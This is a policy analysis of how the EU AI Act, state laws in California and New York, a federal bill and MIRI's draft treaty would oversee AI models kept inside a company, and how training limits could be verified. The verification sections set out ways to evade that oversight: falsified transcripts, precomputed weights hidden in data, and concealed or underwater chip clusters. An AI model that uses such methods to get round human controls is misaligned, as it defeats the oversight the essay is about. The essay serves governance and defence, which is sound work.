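Unless a law compels disclosure, outside assessors see only what a company agrees to show them. But product law usually starts to apply when a company supplies a product to someone else, so it may never cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and for AI systems, which combine a model with software and tools. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this category. The provider must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them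 since August 2026.

One duty can begin during training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

The other duties begin when a provider places the model on the EU market, but they then cover its development too. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that providers of models covered by the Act must manage systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has to assess it during training. A company's duties are much less clear if it never plans to sell the model.

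### Competing readings on internal use

The case that the EU AI Act covers internal use of AI systems is fairly strong. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". But this coverage has limited effect, because the main duties for systems concern listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI research is not on the list.

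The duties that matter for a takeoff apply to models, and the Act covers models that a provider places on the market. It does not mention putting a model into service. Read literally, it does not cover a model that never leaves the company.

Pistillo offers two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. The Act defines it as a first supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge, which arguably covers a company giving its own staff a model to work with. The Commission's guidelines support this reading, since their examples include a model used for internal processes. Pistillo accepts that the reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

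He finds the other argument more persuasive. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, computing power and access to code before it can do much research, so almost any internal research agent would count as such a system. On this reading, the provider's duties for the model would begin when staff started using the agent.

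The same recital contains the best argument against Pistillo. It exempts a provider's own model if the provider uses it only internally, and that use is not needed to supply customers and does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exemption only in a footnote, but it deserves more weight because his preferred argument relies on the sentence just before it. In addition, a recital can help a court interpret a law but cannot create a rule by itself.

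Coverage then depends on whether building a successor is "essential" to providing a product. If a company could have built the successor without the older model, only more slowly, it could argue that the older model was useful but not essential. That argument weakens as AI takes over more of the research, so the case that the Act covers internal models would be strongest when a takeoff was already close. A company could also keep the successor internal, use it to build a third model, and say that no product yet depended on either of them.

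### The research exemptions

The Act also exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Anthropic or OpenAI might claim that this covers an AI that does AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because a general model that also writes marketing copy is not solely for research, and because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

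The Act does not define the distinction between scientific research and product research, so he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation. Under that regulation, scientific research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research can extend to full-scale production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would be scientific research, and improving the RL process for the next commercial model would be product research. It would be hard to describe 30,000 agents building a successor as laboratory scale.

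Pistillo acknowledges two problems with the analogy. Scale alone cannot determine whether a project is scientific, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is no clearer a test, because research into a new learning method may look purely scientific until the company uses it to train its next model.

Another exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. This can have an odd effect when one model builds another, because the developer's work on the successor would be exempt until the successor is released, while the developer's use of the older model for that work could be regulated if the older model is already in service. An AI Office inspector could then ask about the older model's activity but might have to wait until the successor's release to ask about the successor.

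The EU AI Act also has geographic limits. It could reach a Californian company whose staff in Paris used the model, or used research the model had produced elsewhere. If the company kept both the model and its research out of the EU, the Act would probably not apply until the company released something there. No court has settled any of these questions.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out in more detail how providers can meet their duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter comes closer than the Act to regulating rapid self-improvement, because it lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

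Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life and may continue to develop or use the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they expect to improve it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A regulator who read successive reports could follow much of a self-improvement loop.

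But the Code applies only to models that the Act covers, so it does not determine whether the Act covers internal models. A signatory that adopted the narrow reading of the Act could comply fully with the Code and still send no report on its best research model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mentions internal use directly, which avoids the European dispute. As Pistillo notes, it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. Large developers are those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use.

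New York modelled the final version of its RAISE Act on California's law but gave developers less time to report incidents. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Stage covered | Incident reports | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
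| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Whole life of a covered model; internal-only models disputed | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No general audit; the Code calls for outside evaluators in many cases | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Internal use and release | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | January 2026 |
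| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | None | January 2027 |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | Most powerful models and $500 million in revenue | Company's safety practices, and release | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every six months | Not law |

Neither state requires a developer to report how fast its research is going. Incident reports would not provide this information either, because California counts an event as an incident only if something goes wrong, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer whose agents doubled the pace of research every month, as instructed, would have no incident to report.

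### The FRONTIER Act

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. The bill that comes closest for frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that developers' duties would increase with their size and include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans.

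The bill grew out of a broader draft that the two published in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) explains that large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. That is far more access than OpenAI gave any of its four assessors in November. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk included harmful autonomous action by a model without meaningful human oversight, if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Developers would also have had to disclose their risk assessments before releasing a model, but this duty would not have applied to models they never released.

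The main dispute is over what would happen to state laws. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models for three years, while letting them regulate how people use AI. Labour unions and consumer advocates immediately opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An internal research model is hard to classify under this division because the company uses it to build another model. A court would have to decide whether a rule about such a model concerned building or use.

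Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If that meant replacing those laws, and Congress did not copy California's clause on internal use, regulators could know less about unreleased models than they do now. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the panel Keith covered that three years is "a lifetime in AI". If research output doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in that time.

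On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would leave stronger state laws in force. Ten days later, she had still not released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is stronger. The July version would at least preserve laws that apply to everyone, so a suit like California's against OpenAI, which relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, could probably still proceed.

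Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January has to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large Californian developer finishes training a model on 1 February 2027, using 2 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. Its staff, including a few in Paris, then use the model to build a successor, which is ready on 1 August. The company retires the older model without releasing it. Nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

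Six months is a realistic period. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for that long before releasing it.

| Authority | What it would learn about the older model | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, broad reading | That the model exists; then a full report, if the company has signed the Code | During training; then around 1 February |
| EU AI Office, narrow reading | Perhaps that it helped to build the successor | When the company releases the successor in Europe |
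| California's Office of Emergency Services | A summary of the company's assessment of internal risks | Around 1 May and 1 August |
| New York's new AI office | Probably much the same as California | Probably on a similar schedule |
| US government, under current law | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | No deadline |
| US government, if the June draft were law | What the auditors find | At an audit between February and August |

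At a steady pace, the training run would pass 10^25 operations on its fifth day. On the broad reading of the European law, the company would therefore have to notify the Commission by day 19, with 81 days of training left. On the narrow reading, the Commission might hear nothing until after the model had finished its work.

California would learn only a little in either case. The first summary would arrive after three months of internal use, by which time research output would have grown 1.7-fold or 8-fold at the two rates in the earlier timing example. It would describe the company's own judgement of the risk, and the company need not give the state the evidence behind it. California also exempts these summaries from its public records law, so the public might learn nothing.

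An audit every six months would certainly fall within the six months of internal use, but it could fall on the last day. The auditors could then tell the government what had happened, but too late to change how the company built the successor. If the company had replaced the model after three months, there would be a 50% chance that no audit took place while it was in use.

Employees might alert the authorities sooner, since they do not have to wait for a release or a quarterly deadline, and California protects those who report catastrophic risks. But they would have to recognise a dangerous acceleration and be willing to report it even though nobody had broken a rule.

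### Regulating the developer

An unreleased model goes unnoticed mainly because many of these duties depend on what happens to a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, June 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should instead regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI, and identify them by a feature of the company, such as how much it spends on AI research and development.

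One of their reasons is that training computation is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do, since a model can also improve by spending longer on each answer. Better algorithms cause a similar problem. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, then in just over two years a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today using only 10^25, and the American threshold would not cover the new model. A takeoff driven by better algorithms would make any fixed threshold obsolete much sooner.

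Their other main reason is that many risks come from how a company behaves. A company could leave its models open to theft, fail to supervise its agents or let them train their successors without review, whichever model it sells. A rule about those practices would apply to the hypothetical developer throughout the six months.

SB 53 is already a compromise between the two approaches. It uses a model's training computation and a company's revenue to decide who is covered, and then regulates some of the company's general practices. Revenue is a weak test for this purpose, because a company that was funded by investors and had no revenue would not count as a large developer, however capable its internal models were, and would not have to send California the summaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover such a company.

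A spending test would miss a small group that stole a powerful model or found a much cheaper way to train one. It would also leave regulators with a less definite question, because it is easier to check whether a company tested a model than whether the company is careful.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 existing or proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU, looking for a way to apply them to internal models. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use.

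This shows that lawmakers would not need to invent a new kind of law, but it is weaker evidence that existing laws already apply. The review examined what the texts could mean under particular interpretations, and a company's lawyers would argue for different ones. SB 53, which California passed later that year, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so the broad meaning does not apply there. The law covers internal models only because its drafters included a separate clause about them. Pistillo worked on both the review and the later study of the AI Act, so the two are not independent support for a broad reading.

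Stix and colleagues also propose that developers test a model for scheming before using it internally, limit who may use it and for what, and set up a board to oversee those decisions. Developers would give selected government agencies a description of the model's abilities and safeguards before internal use began. In the hypothetical, the government would then have learned about the model by 1 February, whatever the company planned to do with it. Stix and colleagues address these proposals to companies, but a legislature could make them compulsory. Governments already restrict work with dangerous pathogens and new chemicals before anyone sells a product.

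### Cost, confidentiality and expertise

The industry's most prominent cost estimate has little to do with frontier models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, attributes to faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Legislatures enacted 131 of these in 2025, and very few of them regulate how a handful of companies train their largest models.

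The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument when he warns that conflicting state rules cost small businesses the most. But the thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude nearly all small businesses. For the companies they cover, delay would probably cost more than paperwork. Requiring a review before internal use could delay research while competitors abroad continued theirs, which is one reason to seek international limits as well.

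Penalties have to be large enough to outweigh that cost. The June draft allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. At the maximum rate, a violation that lasted a year would cost a company $365 million, which is 73 per cent of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year but only 0.73 per cent for one that makes $50 billion. The AI Act instead allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a model provider's worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for the larger company.

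Confidentiality is a serious concern because a description of an unreleased model could help a competitor or a foreign government, and every extra copy must also be protected. This is a good reason to limit who receives the information and how much technical detail it contains, but a weaker reason to tell nobody, since a company can tell a regulator that a model exists and is building its successor without revealing how the model was trained.

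Regulators may also struggle to understand what they receive. California sends its summaries to an office better known for dealing with wildfires and earthquakes. The June draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years to oversee the whole industry. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least twice that much a year building capacity for outside assessment.

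Under the draft, the federal centre would license private auditors, who can hire specialists more easily than a government can. But companies would choose and pay their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest that critics saw in Anthropic's choice of Accenture. A licence that the government could withdraw would give auditors a reason to be strict, provided someone in government could recognise a bad audit.

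Some of the most useful information about a takeoff takes little expertise to collect. An official with no training in machine learning could record when each model finished training, when staff began using it for research, how much computing power its agents used, and when its successor was ready. If the intervals between these dates kept getting shorter, the official would know to call in specialists.

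## A proposed treaty covering training and research

Current laws make developers assess and report risks but do not limit the size of the models they may train, and one country's limit would do little about a takeoff in another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have therefore drafted a treaty, published with commentary as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The halt is meant to begin before any system can automate AI research, so that a takeoff never starts.

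The draft treaty's oversight of AI development is unusually extensive. It covers chips, training and research in every member country, and it allows members to act against countries that have not joined.

### What the draft would require

The draft sorts training runs by how many arithmetic operations they use:

- It bans runs above 10^24 operations. This is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, took about three times as many.
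- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer must show them its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and supply checkpoints on request. An international technical body can pause the run.
- Runs below 10^22 need no approval.
- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it bans further training above 10^23 operations.

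To stop anyone from training in secret, the treaty would also control the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to these facilities, which is feasible because very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

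Inside the facilities, inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. With current methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing models to run. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

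The draft also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips, but not work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations, interview researchers and track who employs them. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical.

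A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the treaty's Executive Council called for one, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. As drafted, either country could block an inspection of its own territory, which is where the other would most want to inspect. Each would also gather its own intelligence, and a refusal would look suspicious, but it would be weaker evidence than the findings of an inspection.

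Members could use sanctions against violators and then "protective actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They could take the same steps against a country that had never joined. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

### Verifying a training run from its records

An inspector in a data centre cannot see what a chip is computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to work it out afterwards. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, containing the training data, the settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a transcript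 that leads to each fingerprint they found. A fingerprint with no matching transcript would reveal undeclared training.

The sample does not need to be large. If a developer had used 1 per cent of its chips for a secret run and each of those chips had saved a fingerprint, a random sample of 300 chips would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300). But no sample would include chips that the inspectors did not know about, so Shavit's method also requires tracking chips from the factory.

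A developer could also submit a false transcript. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a check in which inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeat the training between them. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals between checkpoints and the inspectors repeat 50, which takes about 5 per cent of the original computation. They would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval if the developer had falsified 100, but only a 5 per cent chance if it had falsified one. Like random reviews of agents' changes, the check would probably expose a largely invented transcript but miss one short session of forbidden training.

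A developer could also cheat by submitting "training" code that overwrites the model's weights with values calculated beforehand and hidden in the data. Rerunning this code would produce a perfect match, so inspectors would have to understand the code as well as run it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests checking a training run by repeating parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust, and by testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly just trained on. It estimates that fingerprinting on the chips themselves is one to five years away. Scher and colleagues estimated two to five years for on-chip monitoring that could resist a capable government, and in 2025 they knew of no significant recent progress towards it. Their draft treaty therefore relies at first on inspectors and cameras.

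*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and leaves open whether outside measurements could verify every chip that lacks built-in security. Its fallback is to cut the power, which works whether or not anyone can verify what a chip is doing. Better verification would mainly let more permitted work continue.

An examiner with only the finished model could not do any of these checks, because its weights do not record how much computation produced them. A verified transcript shows that the developer trained the model as declared, but not that the model is safe.

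### Small runs

The treaty's thresholds matter only in relation to how fast a cluster can reach them. On the fairly optimistic assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, *N* H100 chips complete *C* operations in

*C* / (*N* × 9.9 × 10^14) seconds

The table applies this to clusters of different sizes. Its last column draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten and assumes that nobody is deliberately hiding the site.

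| H100 chips or equivalent | Time to 10^22 (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 (banned above) | Time to 10^26 (the American legal threshold) | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years | Two ordinary AI servers |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
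| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days | Large cooling plant, usually visible by satellite |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | A site that is very hard to miss |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass 10^22 operations in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues chose the numbers partly for this reason. They write that models trained with about 10^22 operations have so far appeared innocuous, and that the technical body could lower the limits if this changed. The draft doesn't specify whether several small runs on the same new model count as one. If they don't, a developer could build a much larger model through a series of unapproved runs.

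Evaluating finished systems would partly close this gap, because a test measures what a model can do even if little computation went into it. The draft already lets the technical body test models from declared runs and adjust the thresholds based on the results. But developers need not declare runs below 10^22, so the body would not know to test those models. Requiring developers to submit every small model would burden many students and hobbyists, and people who wanted to hide their work would ignore the requirement.

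### Undeclared facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten think any such agreement is most likely to fail because of hidden chips. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide chips might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 of them. With 10,000, it could exceed the treaty's limit in just over a day and finish a run of 10^26 operations in four months.

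Sales records would narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could hide the training of a large model by using 100,000 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be difficult. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had an interruption about every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and technicians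 have to fix some common faults by hand. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more probably build underground or disguise a site as ordinary industry.

The treaty would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. If a country had 100 equally suspicious buildings and one concealed a cluster, 20 inspections would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it. Inspectors would need better leads, and to provide them the draft offers informants and their families protection and asylum. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 87 per cent. If the government chose its staff well enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, that figure would fall to 18 per cent.

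The treaty text also sets a more optimistic deadline than its commentary. It gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the commentary's schedule allows two years for the smallest.

Testing finished models would do almost nothing about a hidden facility, because its owner would not submit the model. A test might incidentally reveal undeclared training if a country released a model far more capable than its declared training runs could have produced.

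### Better algorithms

Better algorithms would weaken the treaty's limit, as they would the American threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, an ability that takes *C* operations to reach today would take *C* / 3^*t* after *t* years. A run of 9 × 10^24 operations is nine times the treaty's limit. The same ability would take 3 × 10^24 operations after one year and 10^24 after two, which the treaty allows.

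Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but then it would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. After two years of progress at the historical rate, fewer than two chips could do the work of 16. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This is their main reason for restricting research, which they admit is normally a bad idea. If the restrictions slowed progress to a threefold gain every five years, that ninefold reduction in chips would take ten years instead of two. No one knows how much the restrictions would slow progress. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different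 approach to AI without attracting attention.

This part of the draft lets people keep running existing models, because in 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That reasoning no longer holds up well, since METR has now attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A treaty signed now would need a way to check whether permitted models were doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues expected this to be much harder than detecting a training run, and warned that delay might make it impossible.

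*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting the computation used to run AI as well as to train it. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, its cap on running a system is 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That would limit how fast a system could do research but not which research it did. The proposed ban on training starts at 10^27 operations, a thousand times MIRI's figure. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, in about six years 10^24 operations would be enough to train a system that takes 10^27 today.

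Evaluating finished systems is most useful against this gap, because a more efficient algorithm cannot make a model look less capable in an honest test. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a test afterwards comes too late if the model is already dangerous. A test also cannot detect a better algorithm that nobody has yet used to train a large model.

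### Models that people modify after release

By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations and published the weights of many of them. Anyone can copy a published model, and no treaty could recall the copies, so the draft limits further training instead. It allows at most 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model, but 16 chips could perform that many in 73 days. A developer could train on those chips for nearly a week before needing approval, and a small change to a model's behaviour may take far less training. The limits do not cover new instructions or software tools, which can make a model more useful without any training.

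Scher and colleagues respond that the treaty would at least prevent large modifications. The technical body would also watch for new ways to make old models more capable and could tighten the limits. This response is reasonable if dangerous changes take a lot of computation, but less so if they take little.

Examining future models before release would help more than any later supervision. Examiners could try to remove a model's safeguards or train it for dangerous tasks, and if they succeeded with few resources, the developer could keep the weights private. They would have to anticipate what people might do with better methods years later. Examinations would also not help with models already published.

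### The case against the treaty

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

The surveillance would be intrusive. A government that tracked researchers' jobs and inspected their training data could use the same powers against critics or commercial rivals. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, so the search could spread far beyond the leading companies. Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and they propose narrow powers and joint international control. But forbidden AI research is much harder to recognise than a nuclear plant, and it may use the same mathematics as permitted research.

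The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would control the council, and the head of the technical body could change some limits for 30 days without the council's approval. Scher and colleagues reply that an unregulated race could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good answer only for someone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts that weaker regulation could prevent such a concentration.

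A halt of several decades would also deprive people of whatever a more capable general-purpose model could have done for medicine or science, which might have included saving lives. The draft does allow exceptions for safe, specialised systems, and existing models could remain in use. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction justifies the loss. They do not fully defend their view that developers are failing to make AI safe, so a reader who puts the risk much lower has little reason to agree.

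Getting countries to join may be the most immediate problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and President Trump's rejection of new rules suggests that this has not changed. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. They hope the two powers could use access to chips, security guarantees and, if necessary, sanctions to persuade almost every other country to join. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, on which they model parts of their own, has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea withdrew from it. One such failure would defeat the purpose of MIRI's treaty. The proposed remedy is force, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centre could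 start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent, and the evidence for the strike might be wrong.

Scher and colleagues also propose a gradual route, starting with hotlines, shared information about data centres and notice of large training runs. These steps would be useful even if no ban followed, but notice alone would not prevent a takeoff, since a developer could properly report every training run involved.

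### A single government project

Having fewer developers would also make oversight more manageable. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government brought the development of human-level general AI into one project under its control. She takes no position on whether the government should do this, and asks how to make such a project safer.

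Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Work could move to the next stage only with a safety case. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing one more authority. Staff could call for an emergency pause, and a separate channel would protect those who disagreed with their managers.

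The project would also need a plan for automated research, with oversight that became stricter the more AI sped up the work. This requirement addresses a takeoff more directly than MIRI's limits on training do, because it covers what existing models do inside the developer. In Burtsev's model, a self-sustaining loop can be spread across companies that each look safe alone, and a single supervisor could see the whole loop.

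The government would still have to stop everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests it might use emergency powers to take most of the available computing power, though lawyers dispute whether it could. Outside the project, small runs, hidden facilities, better algorithms and published models would remain problems, and the government would have no authority over foreign developers. Inspectors would therefore still need much of the chip monitoring in MIRI's treaty.

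MIRI wants to prevent a takeoff, while a central government project would probably exist to reach advanced AI before a rival. That goal would give the project's leaders a strong reason to overrule a cautious board. The government would be both developer and overseer, with the same conflict of interest that companies have now and more power to keep its work secret. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors, whistleblower protections and a standing option to abandon the race to limit these problems.

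The two proposals could also be adopted in sequence. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting their restrictions. If several governments ran it together, each would have a reason to check the others' work, although they would first have to agree on who could order the project to stop.
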